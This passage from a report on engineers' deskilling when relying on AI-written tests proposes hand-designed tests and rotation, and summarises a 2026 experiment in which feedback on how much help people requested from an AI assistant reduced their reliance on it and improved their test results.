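Engineers could practise the same skill during ordinary work by designing their own tests before seeing the AI's, which may also make their judgements more accurate. The shop's tester would list tests for the discount, then open the AI's list and learn from the differences. This would take extra time, so a team might do it only for risky features. Under rotation, engineers would take turns designing tests by hand for a few weeks while colleagues supervise the AI, so that someone is always in practice and newcomers get a turn. Both ideas follow from Bainbridge's argument, but none of the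 experiments described here tested either.

A simpler remedy, giving people feedback on how much they rely on AI, has done well in a large experiment, though not with engineers. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) had 704 people practise fractions and then take a test without AI. Most practised with an AI assistant that gave complete answers only on request. Between exercises, some saw how much help they had requested and what this meant for their learning. This feedback roughly halved their odds of asking for a complete answer and raised their odds of success on the test by about half, enough to take someone from a 50 per cent chance of success to 60 per cent. Awarding more points for answers reached with less help made no detectable difference.

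A review tool could give engineers similar feedback, for example by telling a tester who has approved 30 test plans in a row how many tests they added. An experienced tester with a deadline may find this message easier to ignore than the people Maier and colleagues studied, who were practising a basic skill for a short time.
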